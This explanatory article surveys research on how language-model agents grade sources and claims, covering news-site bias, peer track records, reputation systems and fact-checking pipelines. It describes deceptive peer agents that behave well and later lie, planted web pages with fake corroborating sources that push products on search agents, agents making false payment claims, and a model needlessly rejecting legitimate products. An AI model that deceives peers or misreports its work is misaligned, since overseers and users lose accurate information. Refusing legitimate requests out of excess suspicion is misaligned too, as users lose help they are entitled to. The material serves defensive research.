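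This was clearly an error, because the prompt contained both records. The error was less common when Bo and colleagues repeated the test in January 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which usually bet on the better predictor. A slight preference for algorithms remained but was not quite statistically significant. The newer models also rated algorithms above human experts more often than the reverse, so a preference measured in one generation of models may not hold for the next.

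### How models rate news outlets

Expert ratings of real outlets offer a rough standard for judging whether a model's preferences are justified. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, asked six models to classify 2,286 news sites as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. They compared the models' answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate sites on accuracy, transparency and editorial standards.

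The models matched NewsGuard's ratings on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They were less accurate on the reliable sites, where GPT-4o mini rated 32% as unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. A developer who used either model to screen sources would lose about a third of the reliable ones.

Among sites that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models were also more likely to misclassify right-leaning ones. If NewsGuard's ratings fairly summarise a site's record, this is a bias rather than a justified use of the label. Loru and colleagues attribute it to associations in the training data, such as extremist language appearing alongside misinformation, rather than to political loyalty. The same error may partly explain the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets in the AllSides experiment, although nobody checked which of those articles were more accurate.

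Loru and colleagues also asked the models for keywords to explain their ratings. For reliable sites, the models often gave terms about neutrality, transparency and local news. For unreliable sites, they gave terms such as "conspiracy" and "misinformation", and the names Trump and Biden. A politician's name is poor evidence against a news site, since any outlet that covers politics mentions politicians. However, the keywords may not reveal how the models reached their ratings.

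The models rated sites almost as well from the address alone as they did with the homepage. The researchers scored the ratings with F1, a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 with only the address, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. The models therefore seem to have relied heavily on what they had already learned about each site. That is arguably the right basis for a source grade, because a homepage gives little evidence of how accurate a site has been.

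*Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) describes a Llama model that rated an unfamiliar site as having low credibility because it could find no information that the site was reputable. The rating service Media Bias/Fact Check also rated the site low, so the model's answer was correct, but the same reasoning would count against every new source. The proper grade was F, which means that the source's reliability cannot be judged. The captains in Samet's study also tended to read F as a bad mark.

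The Llama model also gave the Bluegrass Institute low credibility because of the think tank's clear ideological slant, although the rating service considered it highly credible. A source's motives are a reason to check its record for errors, but they don't show that it has made any.

Models' preferences can also lead them to well-regarded sources. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) examined notes that language models and people wrote for Community Notes, X's system for adding corrections to posts. The models' notes cited sites with the highest ratings for credibility and factual reporting more often than people's notes did. However, a site's high rating doesn't guarantee that the cited page supports the correction.

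### The missing test of two grades

These experiments test how models treat sources, and none of them requires a separate grade for the claim. Two searches found no test in which a language model assigns or receives both Admiralty-style grades, one for the source and one for the claim. The second search covered research papers but not news or the wider web, so a government or company may have run such a test without publishing a paper.

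The closest work covers only part of the problem. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* covers grades for both the source and the claim but does not use a language model. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) uses a model to grade the sources that other models cite. The grading model sorts each source into one of six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or informal, and flags state-controlled outlets. A formula written by experts then converts these labels into a score from 0 to 100 for the whole response. The score depends on the kind of source, not how often it has been right, and doesn't measure whether a particular claim is true.

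In *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies and found far more work on collecting and analysing information than on verifying it. They also found no standard benchmark for comparing the AI systems.

The test suggested earlier for human raters would also work for a model. If the same claim comes from two sources with different records, only the letter should change. An experimenter could also keep the source the same and add a report from an independent witness, which should improve the number but not the letter. Adding a copy of that report should change neither grade. The results on repetition suggest that many models would fail the last check, and the label swaps suggest that changing the source's name would often change the number as well as the letter.

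## Judging other agents by their track record

A model that knows only a source's name can judge it by little more than its type. A developer can improve these judgments for other agents by keeping a record of their past answers. But some of the models that Zhang, Jiang and Lu tested could tell which of two sources had the better record and still gave that record little weight, so a model may need help using one.

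### Writing the profile before the answer arrives

*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-stage method. In stage one, the model sees several earlier questions and each peer's answers to them, but not the new question or anyone's answer to it. It writes a short profile of the peers, for example that one got all five questions right and the other three got none right. In stage two, the model reads this profile instead of the history, along with the new question and the peers' answers to it, and then gives its own answer.

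The profile is a source grade in words, and the model has to write it without an answer key and without knowing what the source will claim next. One of the old questions asks for the first day of spring in the United States, and four peers give four different dates. A model can credit the right peer only if it knows that the answer is 21 March. Stage one therefore consists of checking the content of old claims, and the profile is only as reliable as those checks. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the models picked out the most reliable of four peers 82% to 100% of the time. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen 3-4B managed 50% to 53% and Qwen 3-8B 40% to 42%, where guessing would give 25%. A model that doesn't understand a subject needs someone else to mark the old answers before it can tell who the experts are.

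### Why a single stage fails

Zhou and colleagues settled on two stages after testing small models that received everything at once. Each model had two peers, one always right and the other always wrong, and a history covering five questions. The researchers trained the models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct final answers.

They then swapped the peers in the test questions, so that the peer with the perfect record gave a wrong answer and the other gave the right one. A model that relied on the record should have done far worse. Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, fell only from 73.0% to 62.2%, and Llama 3.2-3B's rose from 43.2% to 51.4%. The models had apparently learned to judge mostly by the peers' current answers.

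They still depended on their peers, though. When both peers gave wrong answers, Qwen's accuracy on Math500 dropped to 5.4%, compared with 51.4% when it worked alone before any training. It relied heavily on its peers and did little to distinguish reliable ones from unreliable ones.

Rewarding the model in a single stage for both answering correctly and naming the reliable peer lowered its accuracy from 73.0% to 62.2% on Math500 and from 75.7% to 55.4% on LiveCode, a set of programming problems. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortcut. In training, the peer with the good record was also always right about the current question, so the model could earn the reward by naming whichever peer's current answer looked best. Officers who grade an unknown unit by its latest message make the same mistake, which is one source of diagonal ratings.

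With two stages, the same reward raised accuracy to 81.1% on Math500 and 89.2% on LiveCode. The model could no longer use the shortcut, because it had to name a peer before it saw any current answers. Two stages without the extra reward reached 75.7% and 77.0%, little better than one stage, so the method needed both the two stages and the reward.

The Math500 result is less firm than it looks. Every percentage for that test matches a whole number of questions out of 37, which suggests that the test had 37 questions and that the fall from 73.0% to 62.2% was a difference of four questions. The drop on LiveCode, apparently 15 questions out of 74, is better evidence. The two-stage method both hides the current answers and divides a long task into shorter ones, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from the division. Even if hiding the answers doesn't improve accuracy, it keeps the judgment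 of the source separate, because a profile can't depend on answers that the model hasn't seen.

### Ordinary and deceptive peers

The main tests used four peers and compared the two-stage method with a model that saw the peers' current answers but no history. In the ordinary setting, the peers were Gemini 3 Flash and three much weaker models, all trying to answer correctly. In the deceptive setting, Qwen3-30B played all four peers. The researchers gave it the correct answer to defend in one role and had it argue for wrong answers in the other three.

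Gemini 3 Pro was among the strongest models tested. These are its scores when it saw the peers' answers without their reasoning:

| Peers | Test | Alone | Peers' answers, no history | With a free-form profile | With a profile naming the most reliable peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | MMLU-Pro | 87.8% | 87.8% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| Ordinary | GPQA | 90.0% | 90.0% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| Deceptive | MMLU-Pro | 87.8% | 91.1% | 97.8% | 96.7% |
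| Deceptive | GPQA | 90.0% | 90.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% |

With ordinary peers, the profile made no clear difference. The test sets had only 90 questions for MMLU-Pro and 40 for GPQA, so every gap in the first two rows amounts to one or two questions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the profile didn't help because Gemini 3 Pro had little to learn from Gemini 3 Flash, a closely related model with much the same knowledge. Weaker models had more to gain. Qwen 3-4B, after training, went from 42.5% to 70.0% on GPQA with ordinary peers.

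In the table, the profile helped Gemini 3 Pro answer three to six more questions correctly when its peers were deceptive. When those peers also showed their reasoning, the profile raised its MMLU-Pro score from 87.8% to 98.9%, a gain of ten questions. One model had written all the arguments, so their style revealed little about which peers were deceptive, and the track record was a much better guide than the content.

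The record was also perfect, which is the main reason for caution about these gains. The researchers arranged for one peer to be right every time, both in the five rounds of history and on the question being scored. Real agents are rarely so consistent, and a group may have no reliable member. The gains held with two to four peers and with two to eight rounds of history. DeepSeek V3.2, for instance, scored 88.9% on MMLU-Pro after two rounds and 96.7% after eight. All the models date from late 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need less help.

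### When the trusted peer is wrong

Zhou and colleagues repeated the swap test with the two-stage method, and this time the record mattered a great deal. With a free-form profile, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 96.7% to 46.7% when the trusted peer turned wrong and a distrusted one turned right. The model had scored 85.6% alone. The fall shows that the method makes the model rely on its peers' records, as intended, and that this lowers accuracy when the past is a poor guide.

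The profile improves the score as long as the trusted peer and a distrusted one swap places on fewer than about a quarter of the questions. Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.4% without history, and a swap should not change that score because the model has no records to rely on. With the profile, the score is 96.7 − 50*p*, where *p* is the share of questions on which a swap occurs. The two scores are equal when *p* is about 0.25.

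If a peer has answered five out of five questions correctly, the subjective logic formula for turning a record into an opinion gives it an expected accuracy of six-sevenths, or 0.86, with a base rate of 0.5. The chance that its next answer is wrong is 14%, which is still below the break-even point. Even this short record therefore justifies some reliance on an honest peer, but a dishonest peer can choose when to be wrong, and an average over past questions doesn't account for that.

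Models differed greatly in how much weight they gave the profile. GPT-5-mini named the reliable peer for 98.9% of the MMLU-Pro questions, and that peer was always right, so the model could have scored 98.9% by copying that peer. It scored 87.8% because it sometimes gave its own answer instead. The same independence helped in the swap test, where its accuracy fell only to 78.9%, while copying would have scored close to zero. Since deference raises accuracy in the normal test and lowers it in the swap test, the right amount lies somewhere between ignoring the profile and always following it, and depends on how often trusted agents fail in practice.

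In a further test, the researchers made every peer's answer wrong. On GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.5% without history and 35.0% with a profile naming the most reliable peer. When the researchers added the model's own solution, worked out before it saw the peers' answers, the score rose to 55.0%. The same addition raised the score in the normal test from 97.5% to 100%. Working independently first takes little extra work and offers some protection against wrong peers, but the model had scored 90.0% alone, so it still lost many correct answers by deferring to a peer it trusted.

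### What goes into the record

A track record is only as reliable as the method used to score it. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) built a quiz in which a peer's "trust level" was the share of earlier rounds in which it had agreed with the model under test. Models usually lost more correct answers by following their peers than they gained. Agreement is easy to count, but it is a poor substitute for accuracy. Suppose an agent is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. A copy of that agent agrees with it every time, while an independent peer that is right 95% of the time agrees with it on only 77% of questions, because the peer is usually right when the agent is wrong. Ranking by agreement puts the copy first, although it can never correct the agent. A model that scores past answers by its own beliefs, as in Epistemic Context Learning, runs some of the same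 risk.

Agents' own reports of success are no better. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) examined a system in which agents announced that they had fixed software faults, and found that 40% of the claims about code failed when someone checked them. The sample was only ten claims, too few to estimate a general rate. Still, a reputation system that accepted the announcements without checking them would have recorded every one as a success.

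*AgentReputation* (2026) proposes that the record should also show how strong each check was, since a quick automated test and an expert's review do not justify the same confidence. An agent with 50 successes under a weak test may deserve less trust than one with 10 successes under a strict test.

An agent can also learn about a peer from other agents, which is useful when it has never dealt with that peer. But three agents that praise a fourth may all be repeating one experience. The system in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) limits the effect of such repetition by starting from an agent's first-hand evidence and letting others' reports adjust it without overwhelming it.

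How an agent divides up work affects what it can learn about other agents. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) describes an agent choosing between routes from two advisers. Reserving both routes costs slightly less at first than relying on one adviser (1.837 against 1.860), but the agent then learns only that at least one route worked, so it can't credit either adviser. Over three rounds, starting with both costs more, at 9.282 against 8.681 for relying on one adviser. GPT-5.6 Sol made the better long-run choice in all 15 scenarios with this kind of trade-off, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in one.

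Asking a model how much it trusts a peer is also no substitute for a track record. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues paired GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 each with a copy of itself. They tried to create trust through small talk, a scripted conversation or an instruction describing an existing relationship. They measured trust with a psychological questionnaire, with investment games in which one model decides how much money to entrust to the other, and by how easily one model could persuade the other.

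Three rounds of small talk made GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 report more trust in their partners, though the partners had done nothing to earn it. All the methods also made the models easier to persuade with the same arguments. But the correlation between the models' questionnaire answers and their behavior ranged from slightly to strongly negative. A developer who wants to know whether one agent relies too much on another should therefore change the second agent's answers and observe how the first responds, as in the swap test.

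### One score or one for each skill

A single grade misleads when an agent is much better at some tasks than at others. Scoring each skill separately could help, but it divides the agent's record and leaves little evidence for each score.

Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, study a compromise that borrows evidence from related skills at a reduced weight. If an agent has *n*₁ results on the skill in question with an average score of *o*₁, and *n*₂ results on a related skill with an average of *o*₂, the estimate is

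(*n*₁*o*₁ + *βn*₂*o*₂) / (*n*₁ + *βn*₂),

where *β* is the weight of the borrowed evidence. Suppose an agent has succeeded at one of two payment tasks and at 18 of 20 tasks that involve splitting bills. Payments alone give a score of 0.50, and a single overall score would be 0.86. With a *β* of 0.1, the 20 related results count as two, and the estimate is 0.70.

In simulations with 12 agents and four skills, borrowing an agent's results on one skill to help estimate its other skills improved the choice of agent when the agents differed widely, the skills were closely related and each agent had few results per skill. With one result per skill, the agent chosen this way fell short of the best available agent by an average of 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.176 when each skill was scored separately. One overall score was enough when the agents were much alike, and separate scores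 were enough when results were plentiful. Borrowing between unrelated skills made the choices slightly worse, unless the method first estimated from the data how closely the skills were related.

Xia and Wang then looked at published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which a program checks whether an agent has completed its task. The best agent overall completed 48.8% of 168 tasks. Different agents were best at phone tasks, payments and music, and choosing the best agent for each app raised the success rate to 54.2%. Choosing the best agent for each task would have raised it to 79.8%, but nobody could do that in advance.

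The gain of 5.4 points is probably an overestimate. The comparison picks the best agent for each app and scores it on the same tasks, so choosing by app can never look worse than choosing one agent overall, and some of the agents picked will have been lucky. Luck matters most when there are few tasks. On the graded score, which gives partial credit, the gain was 0.06 to 0.09 in groups with 9 to 12 tasks per app, 0.04 with 24 tasks, and 0.01 in a harder set with about 48. Xia and Wang attribute this pattern to how closely the agents' scores on different apps were related, which also varied between the groups. Choosing the agents on half the tasks and scoring them on the other half would show how much of the gain is real.

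Separate scores are still the safer choice where skills clearly differ, as with writing code and giving legal advice. For a group of similar general-purpose agents with a long record, AppWorld gives little reason to expect separate scores to help much.

### New agents and borrowed reputations

A new agent has no record and should get an F, but a system that must choose an agent for a task still has to decide how to treat agents with that grade. Treating newcomers as badly as known fabricators prevents them from earning a record, while treating them much better lets an agent with a bad record return under a new name. The Admiralty Code's definition of F doesn't settle this, because the Code assumes that a source can't easily replace its identity.

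Borrowing evidence between skills, which seems to give newcomers a fair start, is easy to exploit. When an agent has no results on the skill in question, *n*₁ is zero and the formula reduces to *βn*₂*o*₂ / *βn*₂, which equals *o*₂. The small weight *β* and the amount of evidence *n*₂ both cancel out, so one success at an easy task gives the agent a perfect estimated score at a difficult one. In the AppWorld data, Xia and Wang added a fictional agent that was perfect at taking notes and useless at phone tasks. The method chose it for phone tasks, where its ability was 0.94 below that of the best real agent.

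Lowering *β* or limiting how many easy successes count would not prevent this, because both cancel out. Xia and Wang found that it was prevented by letting an agent borrow evidence from other skills only after it has at least one result on the skill in question. This protection is incomplete, since an agent with a single failure on that skill could still win the tasks with 64 easy successes. With two or more failures, 64 were not enough.

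The formula fails here because its score doesn't reflect how little evidence supports it. Subjective logic would handle the newcomer better. One easy success with a weight of 0.1 would raise the newcomer's expected accuracy from a base rate of 0.5 to 0.52, and 24 such successes would raise it to 0.77. That is still high for an agent that has never tried the task, but it would not rank the agent above a proven one. A developer can avoid the problem entirely by giving each newcomer some trial tasks with known answers, as long as the newcomer can't choose which ones.

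### Changed agents under an old name

If a provider replaces an agent's underlying model, or the agent loses access to a database, its name and reputation stay the same.

*Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) tested a mild form of this. Six agents each held one passage of text. Only two of the passages were relevant to each question, and both were needed to answer it. Over 40 questions, a program learned which peers were worth consulting, based on how good an agent's answer was after it had read a peer's answer. The researchers then gave the agents 40 new questions, with or without the saved record.

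When the same two agents still held the relevant passages, the record changed whom the others consulted. The share of choices that went to another agent with a relevant passage rose by 4.9 percentage points for agents running on Qwen3-32B and by 4.1 points for those on Gemma 4 31B. The quality of the final answers did not clearly change. The estimated effects were −1.3 and +0.2 points on a 100-point scale of overlap with the correct answer, and neither was clearly different from zero. Choosing a better source helps only if the source's answer is useful and the reader uses it well. Agents without a saved record also learned as they went, and those running on Gemma had nearly caught up by the second half.

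In a further experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers moved the relevant passages to two agents that had previously held irrelevant ones, so the saved record now pointed to the wrong peers. The record's effect on the score was an estimated 1.4 points worse than when nothing had changed, with a plausible range from 3.5 points worse to 0.7 points better. The program kept updating the record, which may have limited the harm. An agent that wrote one profile and never revised it would be more exposed to such a change.

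Agents can also change on purpose, behaving well only until others rely on them. In *MiniRep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated this with groups of ten agents on 100 programming tasks. Three agents answered honestly for the first 30 tasks and gave wrong answers on the remaining 70. When the three ran on the strongest models, the group's accuracy fell from 83% to 45% if every agent's vote counted equally. It fell only from 79% to 77% with a simple reputation score updated after every task, and from 77% to 51% with TrueSkill, a rating system designed for online games.

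Updating quickly was enough for the simple score because the dishonest agents kept attacking, and each wrong answer lowered their score. An agent that waited to lie until one important decision would have no earlier lies on its record. No reputation system can catch a first lie from the record alone, which is the best argument for checking the claim as well.

### Reputation against a check of the answer

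Zhang and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison of the two. Their system, MiniRep, combines each agent's history with a check of its current answer. The system considers a small language model's estimate of whether the answer is correct, how far the other agents agree, and whether the answer shows signs of manipulation. The table compares MiniRep with equal voting and Beta Reputation, a standard method that converts an agent's good and bad results into a probability. The scores under attack are averages over 112 combinations of agents and attacks.

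| Task | Agents | Equal votes | History only (Beta) | History and current check (MiniRep) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | All honest | 59.3% | 55.3% | 66.8% |
| Mathematics | Three dishonest | 43.8% | 54.4% | 62.0% |
| Programming | All honest | 79.5% | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Programming | Three dishonest | 51.8% | 73.9% | 78.2% |
| Labelling emotions | All honest | 18.5% | 21.5% | 21.8% |
| Labelling emotions | Three dishonest | 10.7% | 19.6% | 21.2% |

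Agents' track records were most useful when some agents were dishonest. Compared with equal voting, using them raised the mathematics score by about 11 points and the programming score by 22. When all agents were honest, track records helped only with emotions. In mathematics, Beta Reputation did no better than a vote among seven agents picked at random, which scored 56.3%.

Adding the current check raised the mathematics score under attack by about eight more points. In programming, MiniRep has almost no advantage over EigenTrust, another history-based method, which scored 77.9%. These are differences between whole systems, and MiniRep also limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same model, so that three equally weighted copies count as at most 1.11 agents. On the emotion task, it also combines answers by a different rule.

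The history-only methods also relied on content checks. Their records came from the same small model that MiniRep used, which assessed every answer after the group had decided. MiniRep also used that assessment before the decision. The comparison therefore shows mainly that a check is more useful before the decision than after it. It doesn't include a system that uses the current check and ignores history. If such a system performed as well as MiniRep, the reputation would be adding nothing.

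Checks also take time and money, so an agent needs to know when another agent's record is good enough that it can skip a check. Chu and Huang tested this in 324 scenarios, each with stated costs and probabilities, so the best choice at every step could be calculated. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 97% of the scenarios, and Qwen3.8 27B did so in 57%.

In one group of 74 scenarios, the models could pay to test a partner before starting work. The test wasn't worth its cost in 32 of them, yet Claude Sonnet 5 tested in 29 of the 32 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one case, the test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by 0.046. Often, no test result could have changed the model's next decision. Skipping a worthwhile test was less common; Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 8 of 42 cases.

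Some models responded to a partner's record in the right direction but were too cautious. In one scenario, the cheapest choice was to keep the ordinary contract after the partner had succeeded and to switch to one that paid for performance after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 instead chose the performance contract after a success and a more expensive guarantee after a failure.

Giving the models the exact probabilities did not reliably help. In the scenarios where Chu and Huang tried this, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones. Part of these models' difficulty was working out what a partner's reliability implied for the decision, and a more accurate grade would not solve that.

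## Checking the claim itself

When a source's track record is missing or misleading, an agent can still test the claim itself. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that agents need such tests for security. Most defences look for hidden instructions in the documents an agent reads, but a false statement in a document can also mislead the agent. For example, an agent may buy airline tickets from a web page that falsely promises a 90% refund on them. Even human experts do no better than chance at spotting lies from the wording alone, so the agent needs evidence from elsewhere. Schlichtkrull proposes automated fact-checking, in which software verifies claims as a journalist would.

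### The steps of a check

One sentence may contain several claims, so a checker first has to separate them. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that reports three emails from Alice about a deadline. The report is true only if the assistant searched the mailbox, the search returned three emails, and the emails are about the deadline. A log of the search can settle the first two points, but someone has to read the emails to settle the third.

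The checker then decides whether the claim is worth checking. Schlichtkrull suggests skipping claims when little depends on them or the agent is already nearly certain. Agents also use the source's reputation to decide. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), agents paid a coin each time they verified a partner's answer, and they checked a partner with a good record far less often than one with no record. This saves coins but makes it easier for a trusted agent to start lying. Occasional random checks would reduce that risk.

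If the claim needs checking, the agent searches for evidence and judges what it finds. The verifier in *TRUST Agents* (2026) compares each passage with the claim and labels the passage as supporting, contradicting or insufficient. It then combines the labels, giving less weight to poor evidence.

The evidence also has sources, which the agent must judge too. Schlichtkrull makes this a separate step, called source criticism. Suppose a company claims that its new battery lasts twice as long as the old one, and an agent finds a press release and a laboratory's test report that both support the claim. The press release comes from the company, so it adds no further support. The test report may add a lot, depending on the laboratory's record. The claim's number grade can therefore depend on the laboratory's letter grade and still be separate from the company's.

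Finally, the agent accepts the claim, rejects it or leaves it undecided, and ideally explains the decision to the user. Developers need to plan how the system will handle undecided claims. *DIASENTINEL* (2026), a system for diabetes screening, has an agent that checks claims against medical guidelines. In a small test, it accepted all 20 supported claims and rejected 16 of the 20 unsupported ones. It answered "uncertain" on three of the other four, but the system's rules treated that answer as a pass.

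### Plausibility, outside evidence and proof

The weakest check is to judge whether a claim sounds plausible. It can be applied to any claim with one call to a model. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, inserted 346 false numbers into financial summaries and asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious ones without giving it any documents. It caught 72.0%. Across several models, the detection rate was 71% to 98% for false percentages, many of which were absurd, but 49% to 86% for false dollar amounts. For example, $71.2 billion is a plausible figure for Boeing's cost of goods, though the true figure is $63.1 billion. Under the Admiralty Code, this check covers only whether a claim is logical, so it can't justify a rating of 1.

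Comparing the claim with outside evidence is a stronger check. A program that compared the same summaries with reference figures and documents caught 91.9% of the errors. This check works only if someone has recorded the fact and the checker can find the record. Schlichtkrull points out that after a disaster, users may want an agent to donate before reliable information about a new charity exists. Many questions also have no single recorded answer. Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) estimate in *WILDSEEK* that 60% of the information requests people send to chatbots call for interpretation, comparison or advice.

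The strongest check is a test or proof that settles the claim, such as running a program or looking up a payment in a bank's ledger. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) describes a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare two dates to settle whether the firm met the deadline, but deciding whether a conflict is material requires judgment. If a developer left that decision to code, the code might approve every disclosure that mentioned a conflict.

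The same pipeline may contain some claims that a tool can settle and others that it can't. In the simulated business of *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), agents made 137 false claims about payments and 70 about product deliveries. The ledger could have settled every payment claim. No tool recorded individual deliveries, and changes in stock levels clearly settled only 4 of the 70 delivery claims. But access to the ledger did not prevent false claims about payments. In 73% of them, the agent had read the ledger within the previous simulated day.

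A test also settles only the exact claim it covers. A digital signature proves who sent a message, but *PCM* (2026) points out that the doubt may be about the sender's honesty. It proposes attaching a record made by someone other than the sender, such as a payment service's record of a transaction.

A good test can also fail if the claim is isolated incorrectly. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a model turn a user's request into a list of rules, which code then compared with the agents' final decision. The code caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke the user's requirements, while a language model checking the same decisions caught 59.0%. The code caught all of them when the researchers supplied a correct list of rules, so its earlier misses came from the model's reading of the request.

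Scientific prediction tools are harder to classify. A program that predicts a protein's shape can also output a confidence score, but *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that a reviewer often can't tell whether the new protein resembles those used to calibrate the score. The program therefore needs its own reliability grade, as a sensor does.

### Fact-checks and source warnings compared

Schlichtkrull's experiment comes closest to giving a model both grades, though in words instead of codes. Each of 19 models played a research agent that had found a misleading document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. The 60 cases covered charity, finance, health, law, politics and useless products. Some versions added a sentence refuting the document, a critical description of its source, or both.

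| Added information | Misleading documents passed on, average of 19 models |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| Fact-check of the claim | 39% |
| Warning about the source | 15% |
| Both | 5% |

Every model passed along fewer documents with the source warning than with the fact-check. This may be because a refuted claim seems like one side of a dispute, which a summary could fairly include, while a document from a known fraudster seems useless. The source warnings may also have been more strongly worded than the fact-checks.

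On average, the two together worked better than either alone, which gives some support for giving an agent both kinds of information. However, all 60 documents were misleading, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The experiment also didn't test combining the same information into a single score, so it can't show that keeping the two separate helped. And the models received correct fact-checks and warnings, which a real agent would have to produce itself.

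### When the agent must find the evidence

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder it is to check a claim when the evidence must be found in a large body of text. They gave a small Qwen model 293 claims to label as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. For real-world claims, the model could also choose a label for conflicting evidence. In one condition, it searched a small collection of evidence that human annotators had already selected. In the other, it searched all of Wikipedia or a large archive of web pages.

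| Claims | Selected evidence | Full collection |
|---|---|---|
| Based on Wikipedia | 81.0% correct | 62.0% correct |
| Based on Wikipedia, written to be difficult | 74.2% | 57.0% |
| From the real world | 65.0% | 36.0% |

Two-thirds of the real-world claims were false, so a checker that always answered "refuted" would have scored 66%.

With the selected evidence, the system's failures to reach a verdict rarely came from not finding evidence. It marked 34 claims as lacking evidence although the annotators had found them true or false, and the model had all the annotators' evidence for 33 of them. The model declined to decide 15 of the 33. It gave a verdict on the other 18, but the system's safety rules overturned it. One rule required claims about what someone had said to have evidence of who said it and when. It blocked ten verdicts, seven of which were correct. In a separate comparison,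 ten models read identical evidence and failed to reach a verdict on 8% to 38% of the claims that annotators had decided.

The full Wikipedia collection produced the opposite error. For 65 claims, the annotators had found too little evidence to decide. The system correctly left 49 of these undecided with the small collection but only 14 with the full one, almost always because it gave a firm verdict instead. It seems to have mistaken pages on the same subject for evidence about the claim, much like a rater who gives a 2 or a 5 when the right grade is a 6. (Some of its verdicts may have been right, if the annotators missed something.)

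An agent that planned its own searches of the full collections made about 8 to 11 model calls per claim, instead of about one, with no reliable gain in accuracy. Ceron and colleagues also found no consistent gain when they turned on web search for three commercial models answering factual questions. The share of accurate claims rose from 0.87 to 0.92 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but hardly changed for GPT-5.4 and fell slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An automated fact-checker scored the claims, so small differences may not mean much.

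### Manipulated web content

An agent that checks a claim on the web may find evidence planted by the same people who made the claim. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* with 44 questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced some of the search results with invented ones promoting a particular product or service, and counted how often the agent recommended it. They tested 13 models on every question, using six kinds of manipulation and a clean version. They kept the invented pages offline.

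The manipulation succeeded in 13.4% of cases on average, ranging from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Text hidden in a page almost never worked. A single page made to look like an authority succeeded 14.2% of the time. Several apparently separate sources that agreed succeeded 24.8% of the time, rising to 37.2% when they also cited one another.

On Gemini 3 Flash, going from one agreeing source to three roughly doubled the success rate, while repeating one source made little difference. The agent was therefore following the Admiralty Code's advice to believe a claim more when other sources confirm it, but it wrongly assumed that sources with different names were independent. To avoid this mistake, an agent needs to find out who runs the sites and where each one got its information.

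Telling agents to scrutinise sources and cross-check claims reduced the success rate in all three models that received the instruction. The rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7.

The researchers also tested for excessive suspicion, using ten requests for add-ons to OpenClaw, a real AI assistant. With genuine search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered none of the ten usefully, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons. GPT-5.4 mini answered all ten well, but with manipulated results it recommended an invented add-on every time. So Claude had a perfect score in the main test, but it also sometimes rejects legitimate products. It did not make this mistake in a few further tests with other software.

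### Agents that check other agents

Singh and Pawar placed checks inside a pipeline of four agents that extracted figures from company filings, analysed them, wrote a report and reviewed it. After the first agent finished, the researchers changed some of its figures. With no checks, 60.7% of the errors remained in the final report. A program that compared numbers with reference figures after every agent cut this to 16.2%, but using the same program only at the end left 58.4%.

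The timing of the check mattered partly because each agent changed the form of the error. A false cost produced a false growth rate, and both then appeared in a sentence about the company's difficulties. These changes made errors harder to detect, even for a program that had the reference figures, whose detection rate fell from 91.9% after the first agent to 67.1% after the last. The rate for GPT-4o, which judged by plausibility, fell from 72.0% to 50.9%. But the comparison was biased towards early checks, because the check at the end could only flag errors, with no later agent left to correct them.

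The program wrongly rejected a correct figure only once in 266 interventions. Even so, the reports averaged 3.93 out of 5 for internal consistency, compared with 4.44 when the program ran only at the end. In 87 of the interventions, the next agent removed the false figure but did not use the correction, which left a gap in the report.

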